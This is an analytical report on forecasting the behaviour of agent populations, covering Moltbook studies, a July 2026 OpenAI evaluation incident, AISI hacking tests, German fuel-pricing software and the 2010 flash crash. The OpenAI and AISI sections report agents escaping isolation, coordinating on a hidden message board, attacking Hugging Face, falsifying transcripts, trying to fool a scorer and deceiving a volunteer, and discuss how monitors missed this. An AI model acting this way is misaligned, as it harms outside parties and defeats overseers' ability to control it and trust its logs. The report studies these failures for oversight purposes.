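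The size of the population depends on what one counts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. But the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts registered a little earlier, an average of 88 each. Wiz also found that the site could not check whether an account was autonomous. Over eight months, only about 185,000 agents posted or commented.

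Researchers can download much of the site's history. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) provides the largest collection, with 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October. The Moltbook Observatory Archive adds new data daily. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) provides a smaller set from the first 12 days, with spam and personal information filtered out.

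After 100 days the Observatory Archive held about 1.7 million comments, although agents had posted 3.86 million in the first two weeks. A study that used the archive to examine who replies to whom could therefore miss many of the replies. The archive also doesn't record which model each agent runs on.

### Patterns shared with people

De Marzo, who also led the conformity experiments described earlier, compared Moltbook with published results for Reddit and Twitter. Some of the comparisons use power laws, in which the share of posts with x comments falls roughly as x^(−α). Posts with at least 10x comments are then 10^(α−1) times rarer than posts with at least x. That factor is about 17 for Moltbook, where α is 2.22, and about six for an α of 1.8, which is typical of Reddit. Huge discussions occur on both sites but are scarcer on Moltbook.

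| Pattern | Moltbook | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post (α) | 2.22 | 1.7–1.9 (Reddit) |
| Subscribers per community (α) | 2.40 | 1.86 (Reddit) |
| How upvotes grow with comments (β) | 0.79 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| How direct replies grow with comments (β) | 1.03 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| How a post's comment growth changes with age | −1.23 | about −1 (Twitter) |

Moltbook differs most clearly from Reddit in how upvotes grow with comments. On both sites, upvotes are proportional to the number of comments raised to a power, β. A discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook.

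De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations for this gap. Hidden disapproval can't account for it, since only 0.31% of votes are downvotes. The gap also remains among authors of similar standing, among posts of the same age, and in discussions where the agents mostly agree. The cause is still unknown. One remaining possibility is that some automated accounts comment a great deal but never vote.

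Similar exponents on Moltbook and Reddit don't necessarily mean similar mechanisms. On both platforms, wider discussions are shallower for their size. On Moltbook, this is because reply chains hardly lengthen as discussions grow. The median discussion with at least 25 comments is three levels deep, and extra comments mostly make it wider. Forecasters would therefore be wrong to infer from the similar exponents that agents hold long conversations.

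The researchers also discarded data from spam bots, which had flooded 0.8% of posts with about 10 million comments, roughly half of all those collected. The analysis of how discussions unfold also leaves out posts with 100 or more comments, because the stored records may be incomplete. These are only 0.49% of posts but hold about 62% of comments, so the findings describe ordinary discussions better than the largest ones.

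### Do the agents influence one another?

Human crowds can produce heavy-tailed popularity by copying one another, but a similar pattern on Moltbook doesn't show that its agents are copying. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for influence directly. They converted each post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar posts have similar vectors. Then they checked whether an agent's posts shifted in meaning after it received votes or commented on another agent's post.

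For votes, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent and compared them with its next ten:

NP = [d(next, low) − d(now, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(now, high)]

Here d is the distance between the average vectors of two sets of posts. "Now" and "next" are the two sets of ten, and "high" and "low" are the 30% of the current posts with the best and worst scores. A positive NP (net progress) means the agent moved towards what others liked and away from what they didn't. The researchers also shuffled the scores at random and recalculated NP. The real and shuffled results were almost identical, and both were centred on zero.

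The researchers compared an agent's 20 posts before it commented on a post with its 20 posts afterwards. The later posts were no closer than the earlier ones to the post it had commented on, and the result was much the same for random posts from the same day. They call this "interaction without influence".

Other studies seem to contradict them. *MoltGraph* (2026) describes comments as triggers for action. For each of three busy agents in one community, 97.32% of comments were followed by comments from other agents on the same post. But busy discussions attract more comments anyway, and the identical percentage for all three agents suggests they often commented on the same posts. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) warns that reply links show association rather than causal intent.

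Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, measured coordination among 90,704 agents over the site's first three weeks. They traced 10,323 cascades, nearly all of them phrases of two to five words that appeared in several agents' posts, and modelled how an agent's chance of adopting a phrase varied with exposure:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = −4.88 + 0.328x − 0.0074x²

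Here p is the probability of adoption and x is the number of exposures. The formula gives a probability of 0.8% with no exposures, 9% after ten and a maximum of about 22% after 22 exposures. This looks like influence with diminishing returns. But in Yee and Koh's other model, which predicts when an agent will adopt a phrase, each extra exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. They treat both results as signs of saturation, although exposure mostly raises adoption in the first model and lowers it in the second. Perhaps the agents that have seen a phrase many times without using it are the least inclined to use it.

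Agents can also use the same phrase without having seen one another's posts. For example, many agents wrote about "my human", but Moltbook's own instructions contained that phrase, so they could all have picked it up there.

Yee and Koh also used their framework to test whether agents solve problems better together. Only 164 of 60,045 technical discussions met its definition of collaboration, and these scored much worse on average than comparable threads with one agent. The score is based on working code and tests, and Yee and Koh acknowledge that agents may have gathered around harder problems, so the result doesn't show that collaboration made the answers worse.

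Differences in the periods studied probably don't explain the dispute over influence. Li, Li and Zhou's study and Yee and Koh's both cover Moltbook's early weeks, and a longer study also found little change in individual agents. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 communities over 100 days. The communities' vocabularies grew further apart, but long-standing members didn't become more alike. Newcomers tended to join communities whose posts already resembled their own, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer.

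Differences in measurement explain more. An agent can reply to a post and then return to its usual subjects, which would produce many replies but no lasting change in its own posts. A community can also change because its membership changes. If aggressive booking agents stayed on a service and polite ones left, the service would become more aggressive without any agent changing its behaviour. A forecast based on how individual agents adapt would miss this, so the forecaster also needs to know which agents will join and leave.

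Brach and colleagues summarise *MoltNet* (2026), another early study, as finding that agents shift towards content that wins upvotes. This conflicts with the vote test above, perhaps because the two studies chose different agents as well as different measures. It is also unclear how much the agents remember. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook's agents as having memory, while Li, Han and colleagues say that they don't appear to have lasting autobiographical memory. An agent that forgets each visit can't use what it learned there on the next one, however strongly other agents influenced it at the time.

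### No world without contact

Unlike the song market, Moltbook has no baseline group of agents acting independently. Shuffled scores and random posts are sensible substitutes, but they can't show what the same agents would have written if they had never read the site.

A better record would show what each agent could read before it wrote. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) had this information in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, a study of thousands of agents that began using a small public wiki in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test. Three simple models of copying, each with one adjustable parameter, reproduced much of the collective pattern, including how many agents met on each page. The agents remembered nothing afterwards, so a population can depend heavily on copying even if its members never learn. This doesn't show that Moltbook works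 the same way, and a model's good fit is weaker evidence than an experiment.

Moltbook's operator could run that experiment by hiding randomly chosen posts from randomly chosen agents and comparing what the two groups wrote next. Recording each agent's model would also show whether agents that sound alike are copies of the same model.

### Telling people from agents

Owners can write posts themselves or tell their agents what to say, so some apparent agent behaviour may be human. This matters most for the posts that made Moltbook famous, in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tries to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, but human intervention will make the timing irregular.

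Ning Li's measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.16. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours have the same mean but give 1.5. He classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced:

| Class | Share of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts |
|---|---|
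| Autonomous | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The method probably misses many autonomous agents. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts on a random half of its visits has a coefficient of √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits. A person could also pass as an autonomous agent by scheduling prompts at regular intervals. And 82% of the agents had posted too rarely to classify.

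Li's main check uses a security breach that took the site offline and forced owners to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But every agent needed its owner to act, so the early returners may just have had attentive owners. The paper also describes a 44-hour outage, but the times it gives are about 68 hours apart. It says in one place that human-influenced agents returned first, and in another that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did.

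The conclusion about the famous posts is therefore less secure than the paper suggests. Li traced six viral themes to their earliest posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with irregular accounts, one began with an account in the unclear range, and the other two could not be classified by timing. But only 15.3% of classifiable agents counted as autonomous. If all four classified themes had started with agents picked at random, there would be about a 51% chance that none was autonomous. Anti-human posts did become seven times rarer after the restart, which fits the idea that people had been promoting them, though the novelty may also have worn off.

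Timing is stronger evidence of coordination. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's main sample, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Independent agents would be unlikely to comment so close together across hundreds of posts. Li concludes that someone was running the accounts with a script, though the comments vary enough that there could have been several operators.

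De Marzo and colleagues argue that Moltbook has too much activity for people to direct every interaction. That is reasonable, and it makes the site-wide patterns more credible as evidence about agents. But a person can start a craze with one post, so the argument is little help in tracing where any particular viral idea came from.

### What could be forecast

Moltbook's averages would have been much easier to forecast than its individual events. De Marzo and colleagues compared posts from the middle of each month from February to August and found that interest faded in nearly the same way every time. A forecaster could have used the February curve to predict how quickly attention to a typical August post would decline. The power law for comments likewise suggests that about 60 of every 1,000 posts with at least 100 comments will reach 1,000, though neither pattern shows which ones. The true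 number is probably lower because the largest discussions are rarer than a pure power law predicts.

These patterns also could not have predicted the breach or the comment flood of 5 February. Even total activity would have been hard to predict from the launch. The number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 and then fell by more than a factor of ten, so extrapolating the early growth would have greatly overestimated later activity.

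No published study appears to have forecast Moltbook's later activity and then checked the forecast. The closest work is De Marzo and colleagues' comparison of the launch with the following months. The weak growth of upvotes, the spread of community sizes and the fading of attention all persisted. Comments per post stopped following a clean power law, and the depth of discussions went from having one typical value to having two. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted in February which patterns would last.

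A proper test would now be easy to run, because the data are public and the largest collection is still growing. A researcher could publish forecasts of the number of active agents next month, the share of posts that will pass 100 comments and the exponent for upvotes, then score them against the assumption that nothing will change. OpenAI's simulation narrowly failed to beat that assumption for a single model, and nobody yet knows whether a forecaster could beat it for an open population.

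## Warning signs and monitoring in the July 2026 OpenAI incident

In a test it ran in July 2026, OpenAI controlled every agent and the computers they ran on, unlike on Moltbook, where nobody owned all the agents. OpenAI's agents still broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out.

The incident happened during an internal test, ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. OpenAI switched off some of its usual protections to measure the full ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but many started leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They reached the internet by exploiting flaws in that server, and from 11 to 13 July a large group attacked Hugging Face, a company that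 hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

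### Who saw the warning signs

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange notes and reach the internet during training | An internal team | The leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the network | On-call staff | They advise that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | The package server fails under the agents' traffic | Incident responders | They repair the server, and testing resumes on 7 July |
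| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | The test continues |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July | The test continues at OpenAI |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual account activity | OpenAI's security staff | They stop the test and find the link to Hugging Face the next day |

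The 27 June alert was the clearest missed chance. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why staff let the run continue. They may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, since scanning a network is normal in a hacking test.

In July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the server. They took it offline, removed the credentials the agents had shared, and blocked the known way in. These repairs were sensible, but they didn't change the agents' tendency to misuse the server. Rebuilding the server also happened to erase the message board.

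From 8 July, nobody at OpenAI was watching for this kind of behaviour. The company already used monitors that read models' chains of thought on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it did not run them on these evaluations.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files their own agents had stored.

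OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its public summary says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Axios took its dates from OpenAI's report, so OpenAI is still the only source for who saw which signs.

### The forecast that nothing would change

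Before restarting the test on 7 July, OpenAI needed to predict what the agents would do next. The simplest forecast was that they would carry on as before, and it would have been right. Agents had been leaving one another notes since 12 May, and they started a new board the day after testing resumed. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run had also used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, the target of the later breach, though OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the two.

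This forecast would have justified keeping the test closed, but it would not have predicted an attack by 700 agents. OpenAI's records did contain clues about which agents were most likely to cause trouble. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had already solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

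A developer could use such a list to decide which agents to watch first. Dropping the unsolved tasks would be safer but would weaken the test, because those tasks are where a more capable model's progress would appear. The developer would first have to find out which unsolved tasks are difficult and which are impossible.

When OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found another warning sign. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. Someone who tracked only the total would have missed this rise, so a monitor needs to grade how serious each case is as well as count cases.

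### Whether an earlier alert would have helped

OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That monitoring wasn't running at the time, and no outsider has checked the claim.

The timing is plausible because agents started the new board at about 16:00 UTC on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers about 60 hours later. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors' recall, the share of real cases they catch. If the deployed system includes those improvements, a fair test would need incidents that were not used to tune it.

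OpenAI also doesn't say how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags one harmless agent in 1,000, a test with 20,000 agents would produce about 20 false alarms. Staff who dismiss that many may also dismiss a real alarm.

The monitor also depends on what agents write in their reasoning. In this incident, the agents wrote very openly about their plans. Astra is less likely to incriminate itself in its reasoning, so a monitor that works on the July records may catch less when used on Astra.

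The alert of 27 June was accurate, reached the right people and led them to the message board, but the run still went ahead. OpenAI therefore now requires staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would probably have stopped the June run if the system had classed the alert as serious enough. OpenAI is also working on a way to shut down evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

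The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reacted much faster on 28 July to an alert during its own hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of a warning about unusual network traffic and had ended every run within an hour. OpenAI had disclosed its incident a week earlier, which may have made AISI quicker to suspect a serious problem. But the agents' misconduct had begun on 25 July and went undetected for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

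Monitoring systems can also become targets. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 secrets stored in the company's internal systems, including credentials for sensors belonging to its security monitoring tool.

### What the investigators could reconstruct

Wijk and colleagues used more than 70,000 messages and files posted on the main board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could follow how an idea spread.

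Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board, not counting files. A few agents became coordinators and assigned work to others. When one agent showed on 11 July that it could extract data from Hugging Face, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack began to rise from about 20%. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

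This looks like a cascade, but there was no baseline of agents deciding independently to compare it with. Almost all the agents ran on the same model and most had impossible tasks, so many might have made the same choice if they had learned of the opportunity separately. Their reasoning suggests, though, that other agents influenced them. OpenAI describes one agent that noted it had no permission to attack Hugging Face and paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

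The participation rate depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents that used the board, but OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 20,000, the attackers were 3.5% of all agents. More than 90% of an established group joined in, though most agents never found that group.

It is also unclear how far the attack would have gone. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The attack faded after that, so its decline is not evidence that the agents changed course or that a safeguard worked.

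### Gaps in the evidence

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. They first received about 285 transcripts, selected because they contained signs of the intrusion. They didn't get a set covering most of the agents on the board until the last visit. To check its coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimate that the final collection includes a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The missing parts include actions that disappeared when an agent's workspace reset and some messages sent through other channels.

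The agents also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, so that they appeared to run one command but ran another. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful ones would be harder to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This seems to conflict with the altered transcripts, unless OpenAI is referring to different runs or logs.

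Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the reviewing agents had deliberately misled them.

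These problems affect some findings more than others. Faulty classification is unlikely to have inflated the number of participants from a few dozen to 1,200, because the board's entries can be counted directly. Claims about what most agents were trying to do, or how well they coordinated, rely much more on the AI analysts' judgement.

### A dispute over independence

Critics objected to the terms of the investigation. One argued that it was not truly independent, because METR and Redwood rely on OpenAI's goodwill for free computing credits and access to future incidents. The critic said OpenAI gets the publicity of an outside inquiry without the full scrutiny, but praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the restrictions.

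OpenAI chose the dates and agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say they took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free credits. They also say that any removals important to their conclusions are marked in the text. They admit that they need good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. These concerns influenced some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

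That answer is frank, and the report includes much that is unflattering to OpenAI. The restrictions on scope are a bigger problem than the removals. The agreed period ran from 26 June, after the first warning signs, to 13 July, before agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but not of why OpenAI's staff failed to stop them.

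### What surprised an expert

Cotra later described five things she had been wrong about when the investigation began. She had expected a few separate escapes, or perhaps several helpers launched by one agent, but found more than a thousand agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. She had thought that reports of agents leaving notes might be garbled, and had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. She was also surprised that they were willing to risk their own tasks for the group and that they tried to falsify records.

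Her surprise is informative because she studies AI risk for a living and already knew that an attack had taken place. But it reflects what she knew at the end of July, and some of OpenAI's staff had seen more than that in May. In the case of the message boards, the failure was more in passing on information than in forecasting.

The cheating itself was not surprising. About ten years earlier, OpenAI had published an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The form the cheating took would have been much harder to foresee. Within hours of starting the main board, agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task. Anyone who thought they were after the answers would have expected them to stop there, but they kept going.

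The agents continued because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. Most of their work from then on, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into learning how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. To predict this behavior, a forecaster would have needed to know what the agents believed about the scorer, including their mistaken beliefs.

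Cotra now expects that by about early 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This forecast will be difficult to score, because an agent may have the ability and never use it, or use it without anyone noticing.

### Carrying a rate to another setting

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI calls the result preliminary and reports only the ratio, not the two rates or the number of runs. It also calls the product ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another.

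If the result holds, a rate measured with reduced safeguards could be 100 times the rate in the live product, so forecasting how customers' agents will behave needs a method closer to deployment simulation.

A hundredfold fall in risk for one agent also may not mean a hundredfold fall for a group. Suppose 1% of agents would start a message board under test settings and 0.01% would under production settings. Among 20,000 agents, the expected number who start one drops from 200 to two, but there is still an 86% chance that at least one does. If the other agents are as willing to join as before, the group's risk has barely changed. If production settings also make them less willing to join, the risk could fall much more than a hundredfold. Testing agents one at a time can't distinguish these cases.

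AISI tested seven models on simulated networks in a total of 122 runs, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The agents did not escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI has found no resulting harm.

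AISI's figures also allow a rough breakdown by model, with the usual 95% ranges:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5–14% |

The overall rate of 8% depends heavily on which models AISI chose. If AISI had used Mythos 5 in every run and it had behaved the same way, the rate would have been about 21%.

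The true ranges are probably wider, because the calculation treats the runs as independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, so the ten runs are more like a few related episodes than ten separate ones.

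The test conditions further limit what the figure shows. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond its task, though agents also misbehaved in some runs without that fault. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

OpenAI's factor of 100 can't be assumed to apply to AISI's 8% rate, because most of AISI's cases involved Anthropic's model, while OpenAI measured its own models with its own instructions on different tasks. Dividing 8% by 100 would imply that about one run in 1,200 would go wrong with normal safeguards. AISI could find the right factor for its test by repeating the challenge with production safeguards, this time on a network closed to the outside world. If the rate were one in 1,200, AISI would need about 3,600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at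 least one case.

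## German fuel prices and the 2010 flash crash

Firms let software make many of their market decisions before anyone built agents on language models, and the results are unusually well documented in two markets. German petrol stations began using pricing software widely around 2017. In the United States, automated trading programs took part in a crash on 6 May 2010 that lasted 36 minutes.

### Spotting the software from its prices

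No public list showed which German stations had bought pricing software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred it from the stations' prices. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time. The paper's January 2021 draft used these reports for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise the final method in a short article of the same name. It tracks four aspects of each station's pricing: how often the price changes in a day, how fast it responds to a rival's change, and how strongly it reacts to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, the researchers looked for the week with the sharpest change, or break. They counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks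 of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

Every record has a week with the sharpest change, even if nothing happened that week, so some of these adopters are probably misidentified. It is reassuring that the breaks cluster in 2017, because accidental breaks would be spread more evenly over the period.

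### Cause or coincidence

Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a good manager might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that makes stations more likely to adopt but doesn't otherwise affect their profits. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, since a head office that backs the software probably helps its stations pay for it. They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin (the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price) by about 15%.

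The method cannot separate the software's effect from that of a change in pricing policy that a brand might make in the same summer. The 2021 draft also used local broadband quality as the instrument, because the software needs a fast connection, and the resulting estimates were similar but somewhat larger.

The pattern across markets is better evidence. If the software only predicted demand more accurately, it should also raise margins at stations with no local competitors, but their margins did not rise significantly. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Clark and Ershov estimate that rise at almost 40%, compared with markets where no station had adopted it.

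The exact sizes are less certain. The 2020 and 2021 versions of the study both gave 9% for the average station, but the figure where both of two rivals adopted rose from 28% to 38%. The 2021 draft also classed 30% of stations as adopters based on three habits instead of four. The finding that everyone has to adopt did not change in these revisions.

Once all the stations in a market had the software, they became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station gains few customers from a price cut if its rival quickly matches it, so it has little reason to cut. Economists call this tacit collusion when it keeps prices high without any agreement. Nobody has shown that the German programs were designed to do this, and the researchers couldn't tell whether rivals had bought the same product.

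### What a trial would have shown

If only one of two stations in a town had tested the software, the trial would have shown no rise in margins, because according to the 2021 draft, margins in such markets did not change. A trial at both stations would also have shown no rise at first, because margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the software. To detect the effect, someone would have had to give the software to all the stations in some towns and none in others, then wait well over a year.

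The same finding makes it risky to extrapolate from early adoption. If stations adopt independently of one another, the share of two-station markets in which both have the software is the square of the share of stations that have it. Taking the 38% figure:

| Stations with the software | Two-station markets where both have it | Average rise in margin across two-station markets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.4% |
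| 20% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 64% | 24% |

Extrapolating linearly from a 1.5% rise at 20% adoption gives about 6% at 80% adoption, a quarter of the figure in the table. Real stations don't adopt independently, but the effect would still accelerate as the software spread.

### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The fuel margins crept up over months. The flash crash happened too fast for most people to react. It began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two regulators responsible for futures and shares. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote its sequence of events at length:

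| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| By 2:45 pm | The program has sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price is falling fast |
| 2:45:28 pm | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the level that morning, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
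| 2:40–3:00 pm | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 pm | The E-Mini is almost back to its earlier price, as are most shares |

The E-Mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

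The fund's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. The rule depends on heavy trading meaning plenty of buyers. That afternoon trading was heavy without plenty of buyers, because high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had begun passing the same contracts back and forth. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. An eightfold rise from 10,000 contracts a minute would raise the program's target from 900 to 7,200.

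Few of the buyers wanted to keep what they bought. According to a passage of the joint report reproduced by Mother Jones (2010), some long-term investors sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts, while others bought only about 50,000. Short-term traders had to absorb the difference. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, then spread the fall from futures to shares. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they bought the cheap futures and sold shares, and an exchange-traded fund that tracks the index fell by about 3%, as the futures had.

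### Reconstructing the crash

The investigators had far better evidence than the outsiders who studied OpenAI's agents. The exchange's audit trail recorded every E-Mini trade in order, with the time to the second and the accounts on both sides. CME Group, which runs the exchange, testified that more than 250 firms and 9,000 user IDs were active at the time. The regulators still took twelve days to publish preliminary findings and almost five months to publish the full report. Their advisory committee's recommendations followed in February 2011, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

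Accounts still differ over what mattered most. The joint report starts with the fund's sale. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. In their account, these traders' programs detect that the price is about to move, take the last few contracts at the old price, and leave slower traders to deal at the new one. This raises costs for market makers, who earn money by standing ready to buy and sell. Market makers respond by holding smaller positions, and a large order can then overwhelm them even without bad news. On this view, another big seller could have set off a similar crash on another day.

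CME Group's evidence shows how fragile the market had become just before the trading pause. The price fell 12.75 points in about half a second after several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts.

These accounts aren't entirely independent, since part of the joint report's explanation of the trigger came from an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis. The researchers also wanted to estimate how much the fast traders' behaviour cost market makers, but after they published their first results, the CFTC closed academic access to the data. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing. The 2010 report had not identified him, although his orders were in the exchange's records.

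### A pause that needs no forecast

The exchange's software halted trading at 2:45:28 without anyone having to understand what was happening. It works as a circuit breaker, a rule that halts a market when a measurable limit is crossed. Whoever sets the limit has to decide what counts as dangerous, but nobody has to predict when the danger will come or which trader will cause it.

CME Group (2010) says the five-second pause gave traders time to enter new orders, which led to the recovery. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening so that nobody gains from being a millisecond faster. The timing supports the case for pauses, but this was only one crash, and we can't test whether the market would have recovered without the pause.

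Trading pauses have side effects. On the same afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators suspected this made matters worse. Orders could go to venues with fewer buyers, so a safeguard that works on one exchange may fail when trading is spread over many. The E-Mini's pause didn't stop some individual shares from falling further after 2:45. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins.

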